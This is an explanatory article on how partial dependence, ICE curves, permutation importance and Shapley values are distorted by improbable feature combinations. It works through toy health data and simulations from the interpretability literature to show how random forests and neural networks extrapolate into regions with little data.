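# Improbable feature combinations in feature-attribution methods: how evenly weighted out-of-distribution points mislead, and what can be done

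## Background: explaining a model by changing one feature at a time

Feature-attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's predictions in terms of its inputs. A hospital might use a model to estimate each patient's risk of heart disease from a dozen measurements. Its doctors will want to know which measurements affect the estimate, and how. If the model is a linear regression, they can look at its coefficients. A random forest, which combines the outputs of hundreds of decision trees, has no coefficients, and a neural network has too many to interpret. So analysts often test the trained model instead, by changing one measurement in a real patient's record, leaving the others as they were, and seeing what the model now predicts.

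However, patients' measurements are correlated. Children weigh less than adults and have lower blood pressure, so changing only the age in a child's record may produce a combination of values that no real patient would have.

### Six people and a model

A record is one row of a dataset, here one person, and a feature is one column. These six people are invented:

| Person | Age | Weight (kg) | Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) |
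|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 30 | 100 |
| B | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| D | 9 | 35 | 105 |
| E | 40 | 65 | 115 |
| F | 70 | 75 | 150 |

The joint distribution of the features describes how often their values occur together. Two of the six people are nine years old and weigh under 40 kg, and nobody is 70 and weighs under 40 kg. A marginal distribution describes one feature on its own. A third of these people are 70, and a third weigh under 40 kg. A conditional distribution describes one feature given the others. All of the nine-year-olds weigh under 40 kg, and none of the 70-year-olds do. If age and weight were independent, the joint frequencies would be the product of the marginal ones, and one person in nine would be a 70-year-old weighing under 40 kg.

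Training turns data into a fitted model, written $f$: a function that takes a value for every feature and returns a prediction. Real ones are usually too complicated to take in at a glance, which is why anybody needs explanation methods, but a made-up one will do for the arithmetic. Let $f$ be the predicted risk of heart disease, in percent:

$$f = \frac{\text{age} \times (\text{weight} + \text{blood pressure} - 100)}{500}$$

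Person A gets 9 × 30 / 500, or 0.54 percent. Person B gets 8 percent and person C 15.4 percent.

### Phantom points

To find out how $f$ uses age, an analyst can list the ages that occur in the data (the grid values) and give every person each of those ages in turn. Yeh and Ngo (2021), in *Bringing a Ruler Into the Black Box*, set this out as an algorithm and call the resulting records "phantom observations". For persons A, B and C the model's predictions come out as follows, with the real records in bold:

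| Person (weight, blood pressure) | Age set to 9 | Age set to 40 | Age set to 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (30 kg, 100 mmHg) | **0.54** | 2.40 | 4.20 |
| B (80 kg, 120 mmHg) | 1.80 | **8.00** | 14.00 |
| C (70 kg, 140 mmHg) | 1.98 | 8.80 | **15.40** |
| Average | 1.44 | 6.40 | 11.20 |

Combining three records with three ages gives nine points, only three of which match people in the data. The other six are phantom points, artificial records that keep a real person's weight and blood pressure but change the age. Yeh and Ngo use the word "phantom" for all nine, including the three that reproduce the original records. In general, $n$ records and $k$ grid values give $n \times k$ points, of which $n$ are real. With 1,000 patients and 60 distinct ages, 59,000 of the 60,000 points are artificial. Collecting more patients doesn't improve the ratio, since each new patient adds one real point and $k-1$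 phantom ones.

Many phantom points are harmless. Changing Person B's age to 70 gives a 70-year-old who weighs 80 kg and has a blood pressure of 120, and there are many such people. Changing Person A's age to 70 gives a 70-year-old who weighs 30 kg, which is improbable, but the algorithm gives both points equal weight.

### ICE curves and partial dependence

Read along a row, the grid gives an individual conditional expectation curve, or ICE curve: one record's prediction as a single feature varies and the rest stay fixed. Write $x_{-j}^{(i)}$ for all of record $i$'s features except feature $j$, the one under study. The ICE curve for record $i$ at a value $v$ is then

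$$\text{ICE}_i(v) = f(v,\; x_{-j}^{(i)})$$

Person A's curve for age runs through 0.54, 2.40 and 4.20. Down the columns, the averages in the bottom row make up the partial dependence curve, or PD curve:

$$\text{PD}(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(v,\; x_{-j}^{(i)}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{ICE}_i(v)$$

The second equality holds by definition, since the PD curve is the average of the ICE curves, with every record weighted $1/n$ at every value of $v$.

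The PD curve came before the individual curves that it averages. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, started from the difficulty of plotting a function of many variables. Fixing all the variables but one makes a plot possible, but the shape of the curve may depend on the values chosen for the rest. Friedman argued that if this dependence is not too strong, an average over the marginal distribution of the other variables is a useful summary. The summary is complete when the model adds the target feature's contribution to that of the others, or multiplies the two. In one of Friedman's examples, a model of income fitted to 9,409 questionnaires from shoppers in the San Francisco Bay Area, the PD curve for age rose to a peak at 45 to 54 and then fell.

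Friedman also suggested computing the single-record curves for a few randomly chosen records, to check how far they strayed from the average. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, made that check into a method of its own by plotting the curves for all the records. They had a good reason. In one simulation they drew 1,000 records with three independent features and an outcome

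$$Y = 0.2X_1 - 5X_2 + 10X_2\,\mathbb{1}(X_3 \ge 0) + \text{noise}$$

The last term applies only when $X_3$ is zero or more, so the outcome's slope in $X_2$ is −5 in about half the records and +5 in the other half. The PD curve of a model fitted to these data was nearly flat, as if $X_2$ had no effect, while the ICE curves showed one set of lines rising and another falling. Because the three features were independent, the misleading PD curve resulted from averaging alone, not from improbable feature combinations.

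In another example, where phantom points are especially useful, Goldstein and colleagues modeled the symptoms of 156 depressed patients after 15 weeks of either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. Switching a patient's treatment in the model creates a sensible phantom point, because it represents the same patient on the other treatment. The PD curve was again flat, but the individual curves changed by between −3 and +3 points on the Hamilton depression scale. The model predicted that married patients would generally do better with therapy and unmarried patients with the drug. Goldstein and colleagues also recommend marking each person's actual value on their curve, as a reminder that the rest of the curve is extrapolation.

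### Permutation importance

A different use of the grid starts from accuracy. Shuffle one feature's values across the records, run the model again, and see how much worse its predictions get. The rise in error is the feature's permutation importance:

$$\text{PI}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[L\big(y_i, f(\tilde{x}^{(i)})\big) - L\big(y_i, f(x^{(i)})\big)\right]$$

Here $y_i$ is the true outcome for record $i$, $L$ measures the error of a prediction, and $\tilde{x}^{(i)}$ is the record with its shuffled value of feature $j$. Suppose the toy model is exactly right about persons A, B and C, and a shuffle changes their ages to 70, 9 and 40. The predictions become 4.20, 1.80 and 8.80, all of them phantom entries from the grid above. The errors are 3.66, 6.20 and 6.60 points, so the importance of age under this shuffle is their average, about 5.5 points.

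Breiman proposed the method for classification in *Random Forests* (2001). Each tree in a forest trains on a random sample that leaves out about a third of the records. Breiman shuffled one variable among the left-out records, ran them through the tree, pooled the trees' predictions and reported the percentage increase in the misclassification rate. In one dataset, used to predict the party of 435 members of Congress from their votes on 16 issues, shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error. Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, give a version that works for any model and advise running it on data kept back from training. They fitted a forest to heart disease records and found that shuffling the number of major blood vessels visible under fluoroscopy raised the classification error by around 87 percent.

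A feature can have a high score and still be replaceable. In Breiman's diabetes data, variable 8 ranked second, after variable 2. A forest that used only variable 2 misclassified 29.7 percent of cases, and adding variable 8 reduced that only to 29.4 percent, compared with 23.1 percent for all the variables, because the two carry some of the same information. Breiman also considered the extreme case of two identical features. A forest will use each about equally often, so shuffling either one increases the error by the same amount, although a new forest could do without one of them. Permutation importance therefore measures how much the fitted model relies on a feature, and is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model retrained without that feature would lose.

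Shuffling a feature also breaks any link it had to the other features. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) gives the example of a shuffled dataset in which some children are retired and some people finished high school before they were born.

### Importance and impact

PD and ICE curves are computed without the true outcomes, so they show how much predictions change but not whether they become more accurate. Following Parr, Wilson and Hamrick, Yeh and Ngo use "feature importance" for a feature's contribution to the model's accuracy and "feature impact" for its effect on the predictions. A feature can have high impact but low importance, because a model can learn to respond strongly to a feature that rarely improves its predictions.

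Yeh and Ngo measure a feature's impact using the slope of each ICE curve between neighboring grid values. They average the absolute slopes over all segments of all the curves, then multiply by the feature's standard deviation so that features on different scales are comparable. In the toy model, the predicted risk rises by 0.06 points per year of age for person A, 0.20 for B and 0.22 for C, which averages to 0.16 before multiplying by the standard deviation.

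They tried the measure on a random forest fitted to the records of 858 patients at a hospital in Caracas, with a cervical biopsy result as the target and 32 features. After scaling each measure to total 100 across the features, some of the rankings came out nearly upside down:

| Feature | Impact | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| Number of pregnancies | 1.3 | 13.1 |
| Molluscum contagiosum (a skin infection) | 9.8 | 0.0 |
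| Pelvic inflammatory disease | 8.9 | 0.0 |

Across all the features, the two measures had a correlation of only 0.35. According to Yeh and Ngo, the two diseases are too rare in the data to do much for overall accuracy, but the prediction changes considerably when the value departs from zero. The size of those figures calls for caution, because the change came mainly where a patient's value was missing and the data preparation had filled in the average, which for a rare disease is a fraction just above zero. Dividing a change in prediction by such a small gap can give a very steep slope. The distinction between importance and impact does not depend on this example, and it matters for what follows because phantom points can distort either quantity.

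### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides a single prediction among the features. Imagine revealing a person's features to the model one at a time and noting how the expected prediction changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the features can be revealed. With $p$ features, and $v(S)$ for the expected prediction when only the features in the set $S$ are known,

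$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $j$.

The difficult term is $v(S)$, because a fitted model needs a value for every feature, as *RelShap* (2026) points out. It cannot run on weight and blood pressure alone, so something has to stand in for the missing age. A common choice is to draw missing values from their marginal distribution, which means taking them from other people's records. For person A, with age still hidden, the average along A's row of the grid is (0.54 + 2.40 + 4.20) / 3, or 2.38 percent. Revealing that A is nine lowers the prediction to 0.54 percent, so in this order age contributes −1.84 percentage points. But that result depends on an average that includes a prediction for a 70-year-old who weighs 30 kg. *Rethinking XAI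 Evaluation*, a 2026 audit of Shapley benchmarks, says that marginal filling often produces impossible combinations. Other ways of filling in missing values lead to different Shapley values, so *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) treats the choice as a modeling decision rather than a computational detail.

### One record, one vote

These methods have practical advantages that explain why they caught on. Hooker and Mentch (2019), who argue against several of them in *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives*, grant that permutation importance, PD curves and ICE curves take little computation, work with any model and have no settings to tune. They also grant that the methods are easy to explain to users, because they are averages or are built from the same simple replacements.

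Those averages give every point the same weight, however unlikely the point is. In the heart disease data that Wright and colleagues use, older patients reach lower maximum heart rates in a stress test, but the PD curve at age 70 averages over everybody's heart rates, including some that are unrealistic for an elderly person. Yeh and Ngo raise the same objection to their own impact measure, which "weights evenly across all phantom points". Their example of an unlikely point is a nine-year-old's health record with only the age changed to 70. They offer a variant that gives distant points less weight.

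Person A is that child. In the column for age 70, A's prediction of 4.20 percent is for a 70-year-old who weighs 30 kg, but it counts as much as the 15.40 percent predicted for person C, who really is 70. The PD curve therefore puts the risk at that age at 11.20 percent. Without A's prediction, it would be 14.70 percent.

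## When a combination of feature values is improbable

A few 70-year-olds do weigh 30 kg, so person A's phantom point at that age is improbable but possible. Other phantom points describe people who could not exist, such as a patient who finished high school before being born, and predictions for them can never be checked. Still others describe ordinary people who happen to be missing from the data. A hospital may well want a prediction for such a patient, and it can check that prediction when one turns up.

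### Impossible, rare or missing by chance

Mixing the features of different records can produce impossible inputs. *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2022) gives the examples of a person who lives in both Idaho and Los Angeles County and a patient whose lowest oxygen level is higher than their average. Its example of a possible but unlikely input combines the youngest age in a set of criminal defendants with the largest number of prior arrests.

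A combination can also be missing from the data by chance. Epidemiologists meet this problem when they compare treatments, because they need some patients of every type to have received each treatment. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, give the example of a sample of 246 people described by two yes/no characteristics. All fifteen people with neither characteristic received the treatment. These data fit equally well with a population in which people of this type always receive the treatment and one in which 1 percent of them go without it but none of those were sampled.

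Zivich and colleagues call that second sample unlucky, but it could easily occur. If each of the 15 people has a 99 percent chance of treatment, the chance that all of them receive it is $0.99^{15}$, or 86 percent. An analyst would need about 300 people of this type to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one untreated person. The analyst can't tell from the data alone which population is the right one, so Zivich and colleagues conclude that the analyst has to rely on background knowledge.

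Even with background knowledge, deciding whether a combination is impossible or just rare can take judgment. Doctors should never give penicillin to a patient with a known penicillin allergy, but mistakes happen, so the probability is not quite zero. Zivich and colleagues are willing to rule out such a combination anyway.

If each feature has only a few possible values, more data will eventually fill a gap that arose by chance. With a continuous feature such as weight, almost every possible combination is missing from any sample, however large, so it is more useful to ask whether there are records nearby. *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Stochastic Positivity Issues* (2025), which deals with continuous treatments such as doses, therefore defines a practical gap as a subgroup with little or no data at some treatment values.

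### Support and density

Write $P$ for the joint distribution of the features. Its support is the set of points that have a positive probability of a record turning up near them, however narrowly one defines "near":

$$\text{supp}(P) = \{x : P(B_r(x)) > 0 \ \text{for every } r > 0\}$$

Here $B_r(x)$ is the ball of radius $r$ around $x$. The density $p(x)$ is the probability per unit of volume around $x$, so integrating it over a region gives the probability of that region.

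Impossible combinations lie outside the support of the data distribution, while rare ones lie inside it where the density is low. A combination missing from a sample by chance may still have an ordinary density, because support and density describe the process that produces the data, not the sample.

Calling a density $p(x)$ low requires a threshold. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, describe the usual choice as a value $\lambda$ such that the region with $p(x) > \lambda$ contains most of the probability, say 95 percent. Any point outside that region counts as improbable, including 5 percent of real records. Similar thresholds appear later as a way to cut curves short.

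They object to this approach because the density depends on how the analyst expresses a feature. Suppose the logarithm of a feature has a standard normal distribution. On the logarithmic scale, the values 0.1 and 10 are equally far from the center and have equal density. On the original scale, the density at 0.1 is 100 times the density at 10, so a threshold could keep 0.1 and reject 10. Le Lan and Dinh show that a suitable change of scale can even make the density uniform, leaving no improbable points. The problem would remain even if the analyst knew the true density exactly.

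The support doesn't have this problem, since a continuous, reversible change of scale cannot make an impossible combination possible. But the support is hard to locate, and Mase and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably draw the line between possible and impossible values from a sample. Assuming a distribution doesn't necessarily help either. A normal distribution has positive density everywhere, so using one to model people's weight formally allows a weight of −10 kg.

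Support and density also determine when permutation importance is on safe ground. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, analyze how accurately various importance measures can be estimated. For permutation importance they need a condition called support positivity: with all features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the joint density must stay between two positive constants, $c$ and $C$, everywhere in that range. No marginal density can then exceed $C$, so the density of the shuffled points is at most $C^2$, and

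$$\text{average error on shuffled points} \le \frac{C^2}{c} \times \text{average error on real points}$$

A model that is accurate enough on real records will therefore be accurate on shuffled ones too. If $c$ is 0.5 and $C$ is 2, the error on shuffled records can be at most eight times the error on real ones. If the density falls to zero anywhere, the bound no longer holds. Paillard and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, because it limits how strongly features can depend on each other. In the heart disease example, a fair number of 70-year-olds would have to weigh 30 kg.

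### Where simple checks fail

Many analysts look for dependent features by computing correlations. That can miss even complete dependence. Take an angle $\theta$, equally likely to have any value from 0 to $2\pi$, and let the two features be $\sin\theta$ and $\cos\theta$. Analysts often encode the time of day this way, so that 23:59 sits next to midnight. The correlation is zero, because the average of $\sin\theta\cos\theta$ is zero and so is the average of each feature. Yet the two always satisfy

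$$\sin^2\theta + \cos^2\theta = 1$$

When time of day is encoded as a sine and a cosine, the support is a circle. Combining the sine for midnight with the cosine for 6 a.m., both 0, gives the center of the circle, which doesn't correspond to any time of day. If time varies continuously, a shuffled pair has zero probability of landing exactly on the circle, so practically all the shuffled points are impossible. A density threshold can't identify them, because a circle has no area and the features therefore have no joint density in the plane.

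*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) therefore recommends using at least one measure that can detect nonlinear dependence, such as the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. In the paper's example of two dependent features with almost no correlation, a correlation test was not significant, but a test using this criterion rejected independence.

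Checking features two at a time can also miss an improbable combination. Mase and colleagues construct a dataset with three yes/no features in which every combination occurs except yes, yes, no. Any two of those three values occur together, so no table or scatter plot of two features would show that the combination is missing.

Even independent features can give unrealistic points if the grid is badly chosen. Suppose 99 people earn between \$20,000 and \$80,000 a year and one earns \$5 million. Ten evenly spaced grid values from the lowest income to the highest would include eight between \$573,000 and \$4.45 million, where the dataset has nobody. These incomes are possible, and the problem comes from the skewed marginal distribution of income alone. Molnar and colleagues recommend using quantiles or randomly chosen real values instead of evenly spaced grids, which they note are the default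 in many software packages. Shuffling avoids this problem because it only reuses values from the data.

### How many shuffled points are improbable

For two normally distributed features it is possible to work out exactly how far shuffling moves the data. Let both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with correlation $\rho$ between them. The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the center after allowing for the correlation:

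$$d^2 = \frac{x_1^2 - 2\rho x_1x_2 + x_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.9, the point (2, 2) has a squared distance $d^2$ of 4.2, while (2, −2) has a squared distance of 80, even though 2 and −2 are equally common values of the second feature. Points with the same $d^2$ form an ellipse. For normal features, these points have the same density, so choosing a cutoff for $d^2$ is equivalent to choosing a density threshold.

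In real records, $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ both average 1 and $x_1x_2$ averages $\rho$. The mean of $d^2$ is therefore $(2 - 2\rho^2)/(1-\rho^2)$, which is 2 whatever the correlation. Shuffling one feature leaves the squares alone but brings the average of $x_1x_2$ down to about zero in a large dataset. The mean becomes

$$\frac{2}{1-\rho^2} = \frac{2}{1-0.81} \approx 10.5$$

To find how many points leave the normal range, draw the ellipse that contains 99 percent of real records. For two normal features, the share of real records with $d^2$ above a value $k$ is $e^{-k/2}$. Setting this to 0.01 gives $k = 9.21$. Next, rotate the axes by taking $s = (x_1+x_2)/\sqrt{2}$, which runs along the ellipse, and $t = (x_1-x_2)/\sqrt{2}$, which runs across it. The distance becomes

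$$d^2 = \frac{s^2}{1+\rho} + \frac{t^2}{1-\rho} = \frac{s^2}{1.9} + \frac{t^2}{0.1}$$

After shuffling, $s$ and $t$ are independent standard normal variables. The second term alone exceeds 9.21 when $t$ is more than 0.96 from zero, which has a probability of 33.7 percent. Including the first term raises the probability to 35.2 percent, calculated by numerical integration. So about 35 percent of shuffled points fall outside an ellipse that contains 99 percent of real records.

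The same calculation for other correlations shows how quickly the problem grows:

| Correlation | Mean squared distance after shuffling | Share outside the 99% ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 4% |
| 0.75 | 4.6 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 10.5 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 20.5 | 51% |

Even at a correlation of 0.5, most of the shuffled points look fairly typical. But these figures are for two normally distributed features, and the Mahalanobis distance accounts only for correlation. The sine and cosine are uncorrelated, so it doesn't separate their impossible combinations from real ones. For every real record $d^2$ equals 2, and after shuffling it still averages 2 and never exceeds 4. The center of the clock, which is impossible, has a distance of zero.

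Real datasets rarely follow a known distribution, so measuring their improbable points requires another method. In *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2019) generated artificial points by drawing each feature independently from its observed values. They counted a point as realistic if at least one real record resembled it on every feature. With a similarity threshold of 0.2, about 86 percent of the points were realistic for data on Titanic passengers, but only about 13 percent were for data on Boston housing, which has more features and stronger relationships among them.

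Of the real records that had been set aside, more than 90 percent of the Boston ones and 90 to 96 percent of the Titanic ones passed the rule. The rest are real people and places that the rule labeled unrealistic because the sample contained nothing similar. The 13 percent figure probably overstates the problem for permutation importance, which changes one feature at a time rather than all at once.

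### The TRIP test

A point may be unusual without being far from the records the model uses for its prediction. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) measures that distance directly for random forests. Each tree in a forest uses a series of yes/no questions to sort a record into a final group, called a leaf, and bases its prediction on the training records in that leaf. Suppose one leaf is for everyone over 55 and contains persons C and F. If person A's age is changed to 70, A lands there too, despite being 40 kg lighter than C and 45 kg lighter than F.

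Some distance is normal even for real records, so the test compares each feature with one that is certain to be independent of the rest:

1. Add a baseline feature, a column of random numbers between 0 and 1, and train the forest.
2. Shuffle the feature under study. Run each shuffled record through every tree, and average its distance to the training records in the leaves that it reaches.
3. Restore that feature, shuffle the baseline instead, and measure the distances again. Each record now has a pair of distances.
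4. Subtract the baseline distance from the other one in each pair, and average the differences over all the records.
5. Swap the two distances within randomly chosen pairs and recompute the average difference. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of these averages that are more extreme than the original.

A low p-value means that shuffling the feature moves records farther from their leaves' training records than chance would explain. The p-value is for the feature as a whole and doesn't show which shuffled points made it low.

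Foote and Krizanc first tried the test on 500 simulated records with eight features. Two had a correlation of 0.75, and the other six were independent. They generated the data ten times and shuffled each feature 25 times per run, for 250 p-values per feature. For the two correlated features, the boxplots of p-values lay between 0.0001 and 0.0002. The median for each independent feature was well above 0.5. Replacing the correlated pair with the sine and cosine of one angle gave similar results, so the test can detect dependence that a correlation would miss.

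The test did not flag weak dependence. In a simulation with a group of three features correlated at 0.25, the lower quartiles of the p-values were above 0.3. That seems reasonable, since a correlation of 0.25 between a single pair of normal features would raise the mean squared Mahalanobis distance only from 2 to 2.13. Foote and Krizanc advise against treating 0.05 as a strict cutoff, because even a small distortion could change the order of features with similar scores.

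They also compared ordinary permutation importance with a conditional version, which shuffles a feature while taking account of the others, and treated the conditional scores as the truth. Features with low p-values had much higher ordinary scores than conditional ones. That gap may overstate the error in the ordinary scores, because Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, argue that conditional scores substantially understate the importance of correlated features. This dispute doesn't affect the p-values, which come only from distances.

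The test's main weakness is that it fails when there are many features. In datasets of 50 to 150 records, with features correlated in blocks of ten, the p-values for dependent features rose as the number of features grew from 10 to 250. With that many features, distances become so similar that shuffling a dependent feature looks much like shuffling the baseline. Other distance formulas didn't solve the problem, and more records helped only slightly.

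Foote and Krizanc's workaround is to compress the features into a few combined ones before training. They reduced 630 genes from a prostate cancer study to seven components. The three with the lowest p-values also had the largest gaps between ordinary and conditional importance, although the 34 test records were too few to expect a decisive result. However, the importance scores then describe groups of genes, so a researcher looking for a single gene would still have to search within those groups.

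## How models answer where they have little data

A phantom point does no harm if the model predicts correctly there. Suppose the toy formula for $f$ gives the true risk of heart disease. Then 4.20 percent is correct for a 70-year-old who weighs 30 kg and has a blood pressure of 100, however rare such people are. But a real model has to learn the risk from patient data, which may include no one like that.

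One small decision tree trained on the six people splits them by age, and its leaf for those over 55 contains persons C and F, with risks of 15.4 and 17.5 percent. A second tree splits them by weight, and its leaf for those under 40 kg contains persons A and D, with risks of 0.54 and 0.72 percent. Each tree predicts the average risk in a leaf, which is within about a percentage point of the true risk for each person in it. If person A's age is changed to 70, the first tree predicts 16.45 percent, while the second still predicts 0.63 percent.

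Errors like these occur only when features are dependent and the model extrapolates badly. If the features were independent, shuffled records would have the same distribution as real ones, and the model would be as accurate on them as on any new data. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) examines what happens when both conditions hold. It is a revision of *Please Stop Permuting Features* and appeared in *Statistics and Computing* in 2021. The revision adds a preferred remedy, which combines realistic replacement values with retraining.

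Hooker and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a permutation score can look odd. The first is that shuffling treats correlated features as if they could change independently. An analyst who shuffles pregnancy to measure its importance in a model that also uses sex will test the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. This would happen even with a perfect model, and whether it matters depends on what the analyst wants to know. The second reason is error in the fitted model, which gives it a different score from the one the true relationship would get under the same shuffle. Hooker and colleagues study this error in their experiments, so they start from a case in which the right score is known.

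### Why a linear model is safe

For a linear model fitted by least squares, Hooker and colleagues prove that correlation has no effect on the formula for permutation importance. Let $\text{VI}_j$ be the total rise in squared error when the analyst shuffles feature $j$, and let $E_\pi$ stand for the average over all shuffles. Then

$$\frac{E_\pi[\text{VI}_j]}{n} = 2\,\hat\beta_j^2\,\text{Var}(x_j)$$

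Here $n$ is the number of records and $\hat\beta_j$ is the coefficient that the model has learned for the feature. The average rise per record is therefore twice the squared coefficient times the feature's variance.

The proof is short. If a shuffle replaces $x_{ij}$ with $x'_{ij}$ and the original error was $e_i$, the new squared error is

$$\big(e_i + \hat\beta_j(x_{ij}-x'_{ij})\big)^2 = e_i^2 + 2e_i\hat\beta_j(x_{ij}-x'_{ij}) + \hat\beta_j^2(x_{ij}-x'_{ij})^2$$

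The first term was already there before the shuffle. The second averages to zero because least squares leaves errors that sum to zero and are uncorrelated with every feature. In the third, the squared gap between a value and a random replacement from the same column averages twice that column's variance, and the other features no longer appear.

For a linear model, every PD and ICE curve for feature $j$ is a straight line with slope $\hat\beta_j$, because the prediction is a constant plus $\hat\beta_j v$ when the other features are fixed. The phantom points are still improbable, but their predictions lie on the same flat surface as those for the real records.

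Correlation can still make the coefficient estimates less precise. In the simulation described next, a correlation of 0.9 roughly doubles the standard error of the two affected coefficients, from about 0.008 to 0.017. This increase hardly matters, because both true coefficients are 1.

### Ten features, two of them correlated

Hooker and colleagues generated outcomes from a linear rule with ten features:

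$$y = x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5+0x_6+0.5x_7+0.8x_8+1.2x_9+1.5x_{10}+\text{noise}$$

Each feature is uniform between 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1. All the features are independent except $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are linked by a Gaussian copula. The copula draws two normal variables with a chosen correlation and converts each to its percentile, so the values stay uniform but rise and fall together. The experiment compared correlations of 0 and 0.9, using 2,000 records and fitting a random forest, a neural network and a linear model.

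Since a uniform feature has a variance of 1/12, the theorem gives the score that each feature should receive at either correlation:

| Feature | Coefficient | Permutation importance under the true rule |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ to $x_5$ | 1 | 0.167 |
| $x_6$ | 0 | 0 |
| $x_7$ | 0.5 | 0.042 |
| $x_8$ | 0.8 | 0.107 |
| $x_9$ | 1.2 | 0.240 |
| $x_{10}$ | 1.5 | 0.375 |

When $x_1$ and $x_2$ were correlated, their scores rose above those of $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, which have the same coefficients, and above those of features with larger coefficients. The bias grew with the correlation. Analysts often choose features by repeatedly dropping the one with the lowest score and refitting the model. Because of this bias, they might keep both $x_1$ and $x_2$, although each adds little once the other is included, and drop a feature that predicts better.

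Foote and Krizanc found a starker reversal in a simulation. They trained forests on 500 records with eight normally distributed features, all with the same variance and a coefficient of 1. Six formed two groups of three, with correlations of 0.75 within each group, and the other two were independent. All eight should have had equal scores under the linear formula, but shuffling ranked the two independent features last.

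The neural network's result depends on how well it has learned the rule. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* repeats the ten-feature simulation 50 times, refitting all three models each time. On fresh data the network had a mean squared error of about 0.01, which equals the variance of the noise and is therefore about as low as the error can get. At a correlation of 0.9, the network's scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ stayed close to those for independent features, as did the linear model's. The forest had an error of 0.12 and again inflated both scores. All three models made predictions at the same kind of improbable points, so those points alone cannot have caused the inflation.

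### How trees fill an empty corner

Hooker and colleagues examined where a forest goes wrong in a simplified problem with two correlated features and an outcome $y = x_1 + \text{noise}$, so $x_2$ has no effect. On a plot with $x_1$ on the horizontal axis and $x_2$ on the vertical axis, the records form a band from the lower left to the upper right, and the upper-left corner is empty.

In a tree with two features, each leaf is a rectangle that has to contain some training records. A leaf that covers the phantom point (0.1, 0.9) therefore has to extend to the band. If it extends downward, it includes records in which both features are low, and the tree predicts about 0.1, which is correct. If it extends to the right, it includes records in which both are high, and the tree predicts about 0.9. If half the trees do each, the forest predicts 0.5, so raising $x_2$ from 0.1 to 0.9 while $x_1$ stays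 at 0.1 appears to add 0.4 to an outcome that doesn't depend on $x_2$.

Trees split on $x_2$ because each split in a forest can usually use only a random subset of the features. When $x_1$ isn't in that subset, $x_2$ is a good substitute. The two are nearly equal in real records, so the substitution reduces accuracy there only slightly, and neither training nor ordinary testing will reveal it.

This explains why a useless feature can look important, but Hooker and colleagues point out that it cannot explain why $x_1$ and $x_2$ both rose in the ten-feature simulation, where each has a coefficient of 1. Trees that rely on $x_1$ predict too low in the empty corner and trees that rely on $x_2$ predict too high, so the two errors can cancel.

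They also attribute the result to how a forest distributes its splits. Because $x_1$ and $x_2$ rise together, their sum varies more, with a variance of 0.315 at a correlation of 0.9, compared with 0.167 if they were independent. Splitting on either one therefore reduces the error more, so the pair gets more of the splits. Features with fewer splits have wider leaves. Averaging over a wide leaf pulls predictions at the edges of the data toward the middle, which flattens the feature's apparent effect and lowers its score. This flattening is weaker for the correlated pair than for the independent features.

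### Why neural networks disagree

Hooker and colleagues found less consistent bias and more instability with neural networks. They trained 100 networks, each with 20 hidden units, on data from the rule $y = x_1 + \text{noise}$, and mapped the standard deviation of the networks' predictions. It was small along the band and increased greatly away from it. Many surfaces fit the band equally well, and the data don't determine which one a network will learn elsewhere.

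Squaring the errors makes this disagreement raise the importance score. Suppose the networks are right on average at a shuffled point, but individual predictions are off by about 0.2. Errors in either direction add to the squared error, by 0.04 on average. That is nearly the score of $x_7$, which does have an effect. Averaging the predictions of many networks would cancel much of this error, but analysts normally explain a single network.

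How a model's predictions behave away from its training data is partly predictable. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and return positive inputs unchanged. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the predictions of very wide two-layer ReLU networks approach a straight line in any direction away from the origin. In their experiments, the predictions became nearly linear almost as soon as the inputs left the training data, and straight lines explained over 99 percent of the variation in them. Such a network will therefore predict a quadratic or cosine function incorrectly outside its training data.

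By contrast, Xu and colleagues proved that these networks recover a linear rule everywhere, given enough data, if the training records cover every direction from the origin. As an example of failure, they give a set of images in which camels appear only in deserts, so some combinations are missing. After centering, features with a correlation of 0.9 cover every direction, though some only thinly, which is consistent with the good result for the network with an error of 0.01. If one feature exactly determined the other, whole directions would be missing and the guarantee would no longer apply.

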